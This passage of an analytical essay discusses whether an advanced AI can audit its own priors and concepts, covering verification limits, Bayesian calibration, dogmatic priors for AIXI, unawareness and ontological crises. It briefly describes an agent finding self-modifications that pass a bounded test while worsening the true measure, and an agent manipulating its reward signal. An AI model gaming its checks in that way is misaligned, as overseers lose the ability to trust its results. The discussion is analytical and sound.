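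Gumbau Mezquita also considers whether finite hardware avoids the problem, since every real computer has a limited number of states. Someone could in principle check a single finite machine by going through all its states. But a memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Boris Trakhtenbrot also proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a logical statement holds for all finite structures, so no universal method would cover every machine the system might become.

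*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects many results of this type. One is that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Großmann criticizes the idea that anyone could guarantee safe AI in general, but concedes that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. A developer can choose to build one of these restricted systems.

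### Bounded tests and provable designs

The gate's task is easier when it has to assess only a limited amount of behaviour. Moser and colleagues show that if there are finitely many proposed versions, and the gate scores each by running it for a fixed number of steps, then it can run them all and accept every version that scores better on this test, and no others.

The guarantee covers only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which every new version scores better on the bounded test and worse on the true measure. For example, suppose the test covers an agent's first hour of operation, and each version gains one point in that hour but loses two points later. Every change would pass the gate, and each would lower the total by one point.

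This example is constructed, and most changes to a system would not behave this way. But an agent that searched millions of possible changes for one that passed the test would be more likely to find one that does than an agent that tried a few changes for reasons unrelated to the test. The more thoroughly a system optimizes for passing its own test, the less reassuring it is that the result describes only a worst case.

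The alternative is to design the system so that the important properties are easy to prove. For example, if a filter blocks any output above 100, an agent can prove that its successor will never output a higher number by examining the filter, without settling whether the successor's reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when the agent's approval of its successor depends on the truth of whatever the successor will prove. As with any verified software, the guarantee depends on the specification being right and the hardware behaving as assumed.

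### Which flaws the theorems hide

Whether a false axiom about numbers can stay hidden depends partly on its form. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a system has this as an axiom and the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample. A calculation can establish this, so the system will eventually run into a contradiction.

Now suppose the system has the opposite axiom, that some even number is an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, when there are no exceptions. No calculation can refute this, because every search leaves larger numbers unexamined. The system might still discover its mistake by proving the conjecture from its other axioms, and a superintelligence would be better at finding such a proof than people are. But if the other axioms don't imply the conjecture, no such proof exists, and the system could correct itself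 only by accepting a new axiom that its existing ones don't prove.

A mistaken belief of this sort may do no harm for a very long time, because it concerns a number that the system never encounters. Flaws that affect what a system does are usually easier to find. Gödel's, Löb's and Rice's theorems don't prevent a system from finding a wrong sign in a calculation, a crash in a program or a failed forecast.

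Even if a system could prove its own soundness, it could still have other flaws. A badly chosen prior is not a false theorem, so someone who starts with far too low a probability for an earthquake can do every later calculation correctly. Likewise, a proof that a plan will achieve a goal can be sound even if the goal is terrible.

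## Testing prior beliefs against evidence

Evidence often corrects a bad prior. Someone who thinks earthquakes almost never happen in her town will change her mind after feeling a few. But this works only if she gave the truth some probability to begin with, and if what she observes is more likely under the truth than under the alternatives.

Statisticians express the first condition by saying that the truth must be in the support of the prior. If there are only a few hypotheses, this means that the true one has a probability above zero. If the hypotheses form a continuous range, like all the biases a coin could have, each exact value may have probability zero, so every interval around the true value, however narrow, must have a probability above zero.

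*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews when having the truth in the support of the prior is enough for a reasoner to learn it. David Freedman proved in 1963 that it is enough for repeated tosses of a coin or rolls of a die. With probability one, the reasoner's beliefs concentrate around the true chances if and only if those chances are in the support of the prior. If each observation has infinitely many possible results, such as the number of emails that arrive in a day with no upper limit, support is still necessary but no longer sufficient. For any two hypotheses about such a process, some prior has the first in its support and yet leads the reasoner to settle on the second when the first is true.

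An agent that acts in the world also has to account for its own actions, which are part of what happens. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent's predictions converge to the truth if one of its hypotheses correctly describes the whole world, including the agent. Such a hypothesis is hard to provide, but they do so for an idealized agent that uses a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device. A real system would probably have to rely on hypotheses that are simpler than the world and therefore, strictly speaking, false.

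### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Suppose a reasoner believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so after h heads and t tails the odds are

1.5^(h − t).

In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, or 1% of the tosses. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails turn even odds into about 4 × 10^17 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, the reasoner has about a 91% chance of being more than 99% certain of one of the two wrong answers.

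More data don't help. After a million tosses the typical distance from zero is about 400, so the reasoner is usually even more certain. Occasionally the lead switches between heads and tails, and the reasoner then becomes just as certain of the other wrong answer.

A predictive check, which compares the actual data with the data expected if a hypothesis is true, exposes the error at once. A coin with a 60% bias should give about 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 49. The actual count of 5,050 heads is more than 19 standard deviations too low. A coin with a 40% bias should give about 4,000 heads, so the actual count is more than 21 standard deviations too high.

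Updating did not reveal this because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. A result of 5,050 heads is extremely improbable under both, but it is far more improbable under 40%, so updating strongly favors 60%. In the same way, a detective who considers only two suspects can become sure of one because the other has a better alibi.

Updating beliefs within a model is different from checking the model itself. The statistician George Box treated science as a series of Bayesian models, which scientists test and replace when they no longer seem to describe reality. Dawid endorsed a similar view in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi later defended this distinction. They compared model checking to Karl Popper's account of science, in which theories face tests they could fail, and argued that good Bayesian statisticians already work this way.

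Once the model has failed, the reasoner's probabilities can't show what should replace it, because they cover only the two failed hypotheses. The data would fit a coin with a bias near 50%, but they would also fit two coins, biased in opposite directions, that somebody keeps swapping. To choose between these, the reasoner needs a way to rank new models, such as a preference for simple ones. That ranking is in effect another prior, which the check has not tested. The right replacement may also require a concept the reasoner lacks.

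The reasoner could have avoided the problem by keeping a little probability in reserve for "something else", but only if it specified what that was. Bayes' rule uses the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "something else" implies no particular number of heads. A specific alternative works very well, even with a tiny prior. If the reasoner had given a fair coin one chance in a million, it would have a 97% chance of favouring the fair coin after 1,500 tosses. The low prior would delay the reasoner, but no amount of updating can raise a prior of zero.

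### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be right

The natural way to test a forecaster's prior is to look at the forecasts it leads to. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. They are coherent if all their probabilities, including those for future days given what happens before them, together obey the laws of probability. Dawid proved that coherent forecasters must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run.

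The theorem applies to any set of days chosen by a rule that uses only information available before each day, such as "days with a forecast near 30%" or "days after a wet Tuesday". Let p be the share of these days on which it rained, and π the average forecast for them. The forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that the gap between p and π shrinks to zero as the number of chosen days grows without limit.

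If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, each day's error is the outcome minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error each day is zero, whatever happened before, so positive and negative errors should cancel over many days. The average error over n days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point for 10,000 days. Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the average error converging to zero as the number of days grows.

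Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature and gives tomorrow's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded the named temperature 80 times. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was about 1 in 1.8 billion. Yet a coherent forecaster must attribute this to coincidence, having already taken the whole record into account in setting tomorrow's forecast, which is still 50%.

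The obvious remedy is to recalibrate. If it has rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the forecaster could say 20% instead of 30% from now on. Dawid points out that this is incoherent, since it gives the same event two different probabilities on the same information. He concludes that forecasters should be willing to do it anyway. They should treat their own probabilities the way a hospital treats a diagnostic computer program, using it while it seems to work and modifying or discarding it when it doesn't. He admits he sees no clear logical principles for when to do this, and no guarantee that the result will be better calibrated.

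In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane asks why he should change anything. A complete prior already determines how a person would respond to every possible sequence of events, including 80 misses out of 100. But he adds that nobody could write down such a prior, because they would have to anticipate every future discovery and how much weight to give it.

Kadane's second point seems to me to weaken his first, if "me" may be any forecaster with a bad record.

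Such a forecaster can answer that its prior was a rough approximation, and that a bad record is a reason to improve it. A superintelligence could give the same answer, since it could not anticipate all of its own discoveries either. If it had also started with some probability that its thermometer reads low, its forecasts would have risen long before the hundredth day. The theorem causes trouble only when the prior leaves out whatever is going wrong, as it did with the coin.

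A forecaster can also be well calibrated overall and still have a bad model. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but a wet day follows a wet day 80% of the time. A forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of the day before, might use the formula

(r + 1)/(n + 2),

where r is the number of wet days among the first n. The forecasts soon settle near 50%, and it rains on half of the days, so the record looks perfect. Anyone who looks only at days after rain will find that it rained on 80% of them. Dawid's theorem covers that test too, so the forecaster was certain of passing it. But somebody has to think of running it, and a forecaster who believes that yesterday's weather is irrelevant has little reason to.

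Oakes's *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) shows that no coherent prior stays calibrated whatever happens. Dawid had doubted that such a prior existed but had not ruled it out. In Oakes's argument, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. For example, rain might have an 80% chance whenever the forecast is below 50%, and a 20% chance otherwise. No forecast can then match the frequency that follows it. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but drivers respond to traffic forecasts and traders to market forecasts, so a system that publishes its predictions could face a mild version of this problem.

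### Belot's charge of arrogance

"Orgulity" is an old word for pride, and Belot thinks a theory of rationality should not require this much confidence. His argument relies on tasks that look hopeless. An agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence has a certain property. Belot's leading example is whether the digits are those of a fraction, such as 1/3, written in binary. A simpler question of the same kind is whether the 1s will eventually stop for good. No finite stretch of digits settles this, because any stretch could continue either way.

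Belot calls an agent open-minded about such a question if it never settles irrevocably on an answer. Whatever digits it has seen, some further digits would make "yes" at least 50% likely, and others would bring it below 50%. An adversary can exploit this by showing 0s until the agent thinks the 1s have probably stopped, then a mixture of digits until it changes its mind, then 0s again, and so on forever. An agent that does settle on an answer avoids this, but it will be wrong about some of the sequences that begin the same way. Every agent therefore fails on infinitely many sequences, yet assigns probability zero to the set of those sequences.

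Belot adds that failure is typical for an open-minded agent, in a topological sense that can be defined with a game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding a finite block of digits. A set of sequences is negligible if the second player can always force the finished sequence to lie outside it, and a property is typical if the sequences without it are negligible. The second player can follow the adversary's recipe on every turn, so the sequences on which an open-minded agent succeeds are negligible.

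Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* applies the same game to weather forecasters. The second player makes it snow exactly when the forecast gives snow less than a 50% chance. By extending the sequence far enough on each turn, this player can repeatedly push the average error above 25 percentage points on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days. Every forecaster is therefore miscalibrated on typical sequences, whatever its prior.

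But topologically typical sequences are very strange. The second player can add enough 1s on one turn to bring the running share of 1s close to 100%, and enough 0s on the next to bring it close to 0%. In a typical sequence, the share therefore swings between these extremes forever, which nobody expects of a real coin. Simon Huttegger objects that topology and probability deal with different things, and that there is no reason for one to dictate the other. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that "typical" failures are likely ones. It doesn't answer the rest of Belot's complaint, because the agent still isn't allowed to give failure even a one-in-a-billion chance.

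In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando works out which questions are affected. She considers agents that give every finite run of digits a nonzero probability. If such an agent is estimating a quantity that finite data can determine to any precision, such as a temperature, its estimates converge to the truth on every sequence. Convergence is still typical if finite data could settle the question in only one direction, as with whether a 1 will ever appear. An agent that expects fair coin tosses stays certain that a 1 will appear even if it sees 0s forever, so it fails on that sequence but succeeds on all others.

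No finite amount of data could settle whether the 1s will eventually stop, so this question belongs to a more complex class. Zaffora Blando proves that, for any such agent whose probabilities a computer can calculate, this class contains some question on which success is negligible. Most of what a self-audit would look for is simpler. Finite data can show whether a system made more than ten mistakes last year. It could also show that the system will make another mistake, but not that it never will. Whether its mistakes will eventually stop for good is a question of Belot's kind.

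Another reply is to change the rules of probability. The convergence theorems rely on countable additivity, which requires that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, someone can believe that a lottery will pick a whole number while giving each particular number a probability of zero. Elga (2016) argues in *Bayesian Humility* that Bayesians who reject the rule may doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth, so Belot's argument does not work against them.

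Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) reply in *Deceptive Credences* that this sort of humility can be ineffective. They examine a proposal by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, who mix an ordinary prior with one that gives probability 1 to everything topologically typical. If the ordinary prior has a weight of 90%, the agent starts with a 10% probability that the share of 1s will swing between the extremes for ever. But the second prior gives probability 1 to the opening digits of one particular sequence. As soon as the data depart from that sequence, the 10% falls to zero and stays there, even if the share of 1s will in fact swing for ever.

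The agent thus starts out believing there is a 10% chance that it will become certain of something false, and then becomes certain anyway. Certainty feels the same and leads to the same decisions whether or not the belief is true. Gong and colleagues therefore refuse to call the agent modest.

Whoever is right about additivity, a system's confidence that its beliefs will converge is no evidence that its prior is good. Kadane describes a forecaster who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This forecaster is coherent and is as certain as any other that its forecasts are well calibrated. Comparing those forecasts with a few days of weather would expose the mistake, and is a better test of the prior than any theorem about the infinite long run.

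### A belief that prevents its own test

An agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions, so a bad prior can stop it from taking the one action that would expose the prior as bad. Forecasters don't have this problem, because they see the weather whatever they predict.

Leike and Hutter prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its prior is therefore about as broad as a prior can be. When such a prior is used only to predict a sequence that a computer could generate, the choice of prior changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee holds for an agent that acts.

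Their construction starts with any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow and any prior of AIXI's kind, under which the agent expects observations and rewards in the usual way. They then define a second environment, "hell" for short. It behaves exactly as the original prior predicts for as long as the agent obeys the rule. If the agent ever deviates, every later reward is zero. The new prior, which they call dogmatic, gives hell a weight of 1/2 and the original prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. Once the weights are scaled to add up to 1, hell has a probability of

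1/(1 + ε).

While the agent obeys, both parts of the prior assign the same probabilities to its observations, so the probability of hell never changes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If obedience is worth more than ε, the agent always obeys.

Suppose obeying yields a reward of 0.5 per step and the agent assigns a 99.9% probability to deviating leading to hell. Deviating then has an expected reward of at most 0.001 per step, even if it would bring the maximum reward of 1 in the other 0.1% of cases, so the agent obeys. After a million steps it still assigns hell the same probability, so it obeys again. If deviating would in fact have yielded 1 per step, the agent has missed half a million in reward and will never find out. The expected reward of deviating already includes the value of what the agent might learn, because the agent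 judges each action by all the rewards that would follow.

In this example, any probability of hell above 50% is enough to keep the agent obedient, because deviating can earn a reward of at most 1 per step.

Checking the agent's predictions would not reveal the flaw, because the agent is well calibrated about everything it observes and both hypotheses would pass. In a self-audit, the system could still check, for each of its important beliefs, whether anything it expects to observe could change that belief. A belief that fails this test may still be true. People who never touch power lines, for example, are right to think that touching one is dangerous, even though they collect no evidence of what would happen to them. But the test would at least distinguish beliefs that have never been tested from those that have held up when evidence could have shown them wrong.

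The theorem proves only that such priors exist, and Leike and Hutter speak of "unlucky or adversarial choices". It gives no reason to think that training would produce one. A belief about a forbidden act usually has other consequences that someone can check without performing the act. A forager who thinks that a mushroom is deadly can have it analysed in a laboratory, or learn that people in the next valley eat it. The dogmatic prior can't be checked this way because hell differs from the ordinary environment only in what happens to this agent after it deviates. A false belief with no other consequences is possible, but it would be odd to acquire one.

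### The price of finding out

Leike and Hutter mention a remedy, making the agent explore even when it expects exploring to turn out worse. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, studies a method called Thompson sampling. From time to time, the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to their current probabilities, and acts for a while as though it were true. An agent that assigns hell a probability of 99.9% will pick some other hypothesis about once in a thousand draws. If deviating is the best action under that hypothesis, the agent will deviate, and a single positive reward would refute hell.

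Leike proves that the value of this method approaches that of the best possible behaviour. The proof only compares the agent with the best behaviour from its current position onwards, so an agent that has fallen into a trap where every action gives zero reward counts as behaving optimally. To show that the agent's average loss over time keeps shrinking, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

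If a mistake is reversible, the obedient agent risks only a few rewards of 0.5 by exploring, and it could gain an extra 0.5 a step from then on. If hell is real, a single deviation loses the agent 0.5 a step forever. Forced exploration counters a dogmatic prior by overriding the agent's judgment, but it also overrides correct warnings. An agent that tries 100 unfamiliar actions, each with an independent 1% chance of permanent ruin, has only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

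A superintelligence could do better than blind trial by starting with actions it can undo, testing others in a simulation or on a small scale, and looking for indirect evidence. Each method relies on some assumption, such as that the simulation resembles the world in the relevant respect. A bad prior will do the most damage when an action is impossible to undo or test in advance, because the agent then has to judge how likely disaster is before it acts.

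### Hypotheses that predict the same data

Some hypotheses fit an agent's data equally well, however the agent analyses it. In Belot's example, a coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter, and it favours either heads or tails by two to one. Someone who hears only the results of the tosses will soon learn which side the coin favours. But a nickel and a quarter with the same bias give every sequence of tosses the same probability. If the listener started 80% sure that the coin was a quarter, she will still be 80% sure after a million tosses.

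Statisticians call this nonidentifiability. Unlike in the cases behind Belot's charge of arrogance, a Bayesian who understands the set-up doesn't expect to learn the denomination. Nonidentifiability also depends on what evidence is available, since anyone who can look at the coin or weigh it will know its denomination within seconds. Before a system concludes that it can't answer a question, it should therefore ask which other data would separate the hypotheses and whether it could get them.

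A tie like this changes what an agent should do only if the hypotheses differ on something the agent cares about. If she is only betting on tosses, the denomination makes no difference. Suppose instead that someone offers her 15 cents for the coin, unseen. If she gives a quarter 80% and the other two 10% each, the coin is worth 21.5 cents to her on average, and she should refuse. A second listener who gives a quarter 20% and the others 40% each values it at 11 cents and should accept. Both heard the same million tosses and updated on them correctly.

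Looking at the coin would quickly settle the matter. Some disputes in anthropics, the study of how to reason from one's own existence as an observer, may have no such test. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and ten if it lands tails, and no other people exist. Each person wakes in an identical room, knows the set-up, and can't see whether there are others. What probability should each person give to tails?

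Under the self-sampling assumption, a rule named by Bostrom, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Someone will wake in a room like this whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the probability of tails is 50%. Under its main rival, the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates ten times as many observers as heads, so the probability of tails is 10/11, or about 91%.

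Repeating the experiment would not show which rule is right. In 1,000 runs, about 500 tosses would land tails, and those tosses would create about 5,000 of the roughly 5,500 people. Supporters of both rules accept these numbers but disagree about whether a person in one of the rooms should go by the share of tosses or the share of people. If one rule is wrong, a superintelligence that started with it would never see a prediction fail because of that rule.

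The choice can still affect what it does. Suppose each person may accept a bet that pays $1 if the coin landed tails and costs $2 if it landed heads. Someone who cares only about her own money expects to lose 50 cents on average under the first rule and to gain about 73 cents under the second, so whether she bets depends on the rule. If she instead wants to maximize the total winnings of everyone created, and knows that they will all choose alike, accepting wins the group $10 on tails and loses it $2 on heads, so at these stakes she should accept under either rule.

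## Noticing that a needed concept is missing

When all of a reasoner's hypotheses fail, it may lack the concepts to state the right hypothesis. This is a different problem from giving the truth a prior probability of zero, because the reasoner who was sure that a coin was biased still knew what a fair coin would be.

Schipper (2014) distinguishes a lack of information from a lack of conception in *Unawareness*, a survey of how economists model the subject. Someone who doesn't know whether it rained in Lima yesterday lacks information, but can say what would settle the question. A doctor in 1948 had no conception of AIDS, so she could not ask whether a patient had it.

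The word "unaware" covers several conditions, including not attending to something and lacking the concept of it. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2015) gives the example of Inspector Gregory, who overlooks the fact that a dog did nothing in the night until Sherlock Holmes mentions it. Gregory had every concept he needed but wasn't attending, whereas someone who has never learned any physics can't think about black holes, however hard they try. A superintelligence could correct much of its inattention by working through combinations of its existing concepts, but that search would not reach a concept that those combinations can't express.

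### A theorem about unawareness

Economists usually describe what an agent knows with a state space Ω, the set of all possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of states in which it rains. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that event E has happened, U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". Ω is also an event, and it represents anything that is true in every state.

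Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that models of this kind have no room for unawareness if four assumptions hold in every state:

- Plausibility: if an agent is unaware of an event, she doesn't know that it has happened, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know.
- KU introspection: she never knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it.
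- AU introspection: if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Necessitation: she knows whatever is true in every state, such as that it is raining or not raining.

Suppose that in some state she is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is then unaware of U(E), her own unawareness of E. By plausibility, she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E). But by KU introspection, "she doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state, so it is the event Ω, and necessitation says that she does know Ω. This is a contradiction, so there is no such state. In symbols, with ⊆ for "is contained in" and ∅ for the empty set,

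U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Weakening necessitation doesn't help much. Dekel and colleagues replace it with the assumption that an agent who is aware of an event knows obvious truths about it, such as that the event implies itself. Under this assumption, an agent who is unaware of even one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

The trouble comes partly from treating events as sets of states. Dekel and colleagues describe a night on which a dog would have barked at a human intruder and a cat would have howled at an intruding dog. Neither animal makes a sound, but Dr Watson fails to conclude that there was no intruder. In a simple model, Watson is unaware of the human intruder in exactly one state, the one with no intruder. "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" and "there was no intruder" are therefore the same event. Watson can think about the second, so the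 model implies that he is aware of his own unawareness.

If an AI described its own knowledge with such a model and made these four assumptions, it would conclude that it lacked no concepts. The conclusion would be worthless because it would follow for any ontology, however poor.

### Why nobody can name the concept they lack

The assumption that matters most for self-audit is KU introspection, which says that no one can know she is unaware of a specific event. Dekel and colleagues argue that if she knew this, she would have to be unaware of the event. But she would also need to have the event in mind, which would make her aware of it. An entry on a list of her own missing concepts would therefore be false as soon as she understood it.

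The assumption still allows one person to know what another is unaware of. In an example Schipper uses, the owner of a firm knows of a possible lawsuit and knows that a potential buyer has never thought of it. The buyer likewise knows of a possible invention that the owner has never thought of.

People can also use a description to refer to a concept they lack. A first-year student can know that she lacks the concept that "cohomology" expresses, because she has seen the word in book titles. Dekel and colleagues set such cases aside. They use "unawareness" to mean failing to foresee a possibility, which doesn't cover a doctor who hears the word "AIDS" and knows that she can't say what it means. A system that reads other people's work can list unfamiliar words and learn what they mean, but this method can't find a concept that nobody has yet.

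### Models that leave room for unawareness

Dekel and colleagues suggested a solution themselves. The analyst's states describe the world completely, but the agent's own picture of a state can leave things out, so a proposition she has never thought of is neither true nor false in it. Later models develop this idea. In one by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, each agent reasons in a smaller state space that omits what the agent can't express. The firm owner's space includes the lawsuit but not the invention, and the buyer's includes the invention but not the lawsuit.

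Fritz and Lederman object that the theorem doesn't support its title. An economist modeling rational people who doubt one another's rationality must include states in which those people act irrationally. She doesn't expect these states to occur, but she needs them to represent what the people believe. Similarly, some states in a model of unawareness only represent what the agent can't rule out, and Fritz and Lederman see no reason for the assumptions about unawareness to hold there. Dekel and colleagues already let ordinary logic fail in such states. Fritz and Lederman keep the logic and let KU introspection fail there instead. They give a three-state model in which all four assumptions hold in the real state and the agent is still unaware of something.

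This is a good objection because the proof requires "she doesn't know U(E)" to be true in every state, including states that describe no real situation, but the argument for KU introspection concerns only real agents.

*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) keeps KU introspection and weakens plausibility. Its model contains partial possibilities, which settle some questions and leave others open. More detailed possibilities refine them. An agent is aware of an event if she can split every possibility she is aware of into a version where the event happens and a version where it doesn't. In the Watson example, there is a possibility where the dog barked, one where it didn't, and one that leaves the question open. If the dog is silent, Watson is aware only of the open possibility, so he can't split it into the other two.

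In this model too, "Watson doesn't know that he is unaware of the barking" is true in every possibility, so it is the same event as "it is raining or it isn't". Watson knows that event under its second description. Holliday concludes that plausibility is too strong an assumption when the event is trivial, and he shows that his models satisfy the other assumptions once plausibility has an exception for such cases.

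Holliday's model can also represent overconfidence that comes from a missing concept. For example, an investor believes he knows a firm is profitable, but the firm is losing money and hiding it through a sophisticated kind of fraud he has never heard of. Had he known about such fraud, he might have realized that none of his checks ruled it out. He may have carefully considered every way he could think of that he might be wrong and still missed this one. A superintelligence's list of its own possible errors would likewise leave out any that it lacked the concepts to think of.

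### Knowing that something is missing

An agent can know that she lacks some concept without knowing which. Fritz and Lederman give an example with four states. In state 1, the real one, the agent can't rule out any of the others, and she has no concept that separates states 2, 3 and 4. In state 2 she lacks a concept that separates 3 from 4, in state 3 one that separates 2 from 4, and in state 4 one that separates 2 from 3. She lacks a concept in every state she might be in, so she knows that she lacks one.

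But she can't know this about any particular event. An event either happens or doesn't happen in each of states 2, 3 and 4, so it must have the same outcome in at least two of them. If the outcome is the same in 3 and 4, for example, then in state 2 she has all the distinctions she needs to be aware of the event. Since she can't rule out being in state 2, she can't know that she is unaware of it.

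An agent may also be unsure whether she lacks a concept. According to Schipper, an early logic by Halpern and Rêgo could not describe such an agent, and they fixed this in 2013.

Experience can make such a belief fairly precise. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 beetles, and 40 of the species in her collection appear only once. A rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next beetle belongs to a species she hasn't caught as 40/1,000, or 4%. She can make this estimate without knowing what the new species will look like. A system could similarly count how often it has had to add a concept to its ontology. But the rule depends on the naturalist recognizing a new species when she catches one. If she can't tell two species apart, she will count them as one, and her estimate will be too low.

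The belief that something is missing is useful mainly for planning. Dekel and colleagues mention a man who has a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. He could not have put the regulations in his contract, but he could have set aside a tenth of the budget for surprises and agreed on how to renegotiate. A system could similarly prefer plans that it can reverse, and put less trust in any argument that begins by listing all the possibilities. But it can't reject a plan just because a concept might be missing, since the same objection applies equally to every alternative, including doing nothing.

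### What a missing concept leaves behind

A missing concept often makes a system treat different things as the same. Two samples that fit the same description then keep behaving differently, and more data doesn't reduce the errors. Ordinary noise can look like this too, so one test is whether past errors help to predict the next one. If they do, the system's model is missing some regularity, and it may need a new concept to express it.

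Chemists had this problem with atomic weights. In 1815 William Prout proposed that every atom's weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Carbon, nitrogen and oxygen fitted well, at about 12, 14 and 16, but chlorine came out at about 35.5, and more careful measurements didn't remove the half. Some chemists proposed a smaller unit. After Jean Stas published very precise measurements in the 1860s, most gave up the rule.

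Chemists couldn't keep Prout's rule, but without it they couldn't explain why so many elements had weights close to whole numbers. Robert Strutt calculated in 1901 that the odds against this happening by chance were about 1,000 to one. Nearly all chemists, whatever they thought of the rule, assumed that all atoms of an element have the same weight. William Crookes had suggested in 1886 that they might not, but he couldn't confirm it.

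Then chemists studying radioactivity found substances that decayed at different rates but that no chemical method could separate. In 1913 Frederick Soddy named them isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. A year later, Theodore Richards and Max Lembert found that lead from radioactive minerals was measurably lighter than ordinary lead. By 1920 Francis Aston had separated chlorine into atoms of weight 35 and 37. If three-quarters of chlorine atoms weigh 35 and a quarter weigh 37, the average is 35.5.

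The errors had been visible for about a century. They were strong evidence that something was wrong with the chemists' picture, but they didn't show what it was. Measuring the same quantity more precisely only confirmed the puzzle, and the decisive evidence came from a different kind of observation. A superintelligence might have found the answer much sooner, since a mixture is a simple explanation for a value halfway between two whole numbers, and it could have considered thousands of such explanations and worked out how to test them.

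Some missing concepts cause no such errors. Suppose a system manages a large garden for a charity. Years ago, the charity's director promised the garden's dying owner that an old pear tree would stay. The system has a recording of the conversation, but it represents speech only as sounds people make and has no concept of a promise. It forecasts plant growth, costs and visitor numbers. The director has since died, and nobody else knows what he said. The system predicts that removing the tree will save £400 a year without reducing visitor numbers. It removes the tree, and both predictions turn out to be correct.

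The concept of a promise would have given the system a reason to keep the tree, or at least to ask someone. But it would not have improved any of those forecasts, so no record of prediction errors, however long, would have revealed that the concept was missing.

The example depends on how little the system predicts. A system that also had to predict what people say and do would need something like the concept of a promise, because people often keep promises and complain about broken ones. A superintelligence that had learned from human writing would almost certainly have it. So it is hard to find a moral concept that people use but such a system would entirely lack. The system might, however, use the concept only to predict people and give it no weight in its own choices. And if a moral concept has never occurred to anyone, people make no complaints based on it for the system to predict.

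### Translating goals into new concepts

Acquiring a better concept can create a new problem if the agent defined its goals using its old ones. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2018) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects, its utility function may refer to things that its new ontology doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. This particular goal would survive, but only because physicists have worked out how to define temperature in quantum terms.

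An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, because those stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the designers want changes in the world, for which the signal is only a proxy, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

He proposes a translation instead. Both the old and the new ontology are models with a finite number of hidden states. In each model, the agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and the state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes. The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each new state into probabilities over the old states, and for a second map that goes the other way. The translated utility of a new state s is then the average

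U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o),

where o runs over the old states and U is the old utility function.

To choose the maps, a computer checks how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions. It translates a new state into the old model's terms, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, translates that prediction back, and compares it with the new model's direct prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares the models' predictions of what the agent will see. The best pair of maps has the smallest total mismatch, which de Blanc measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

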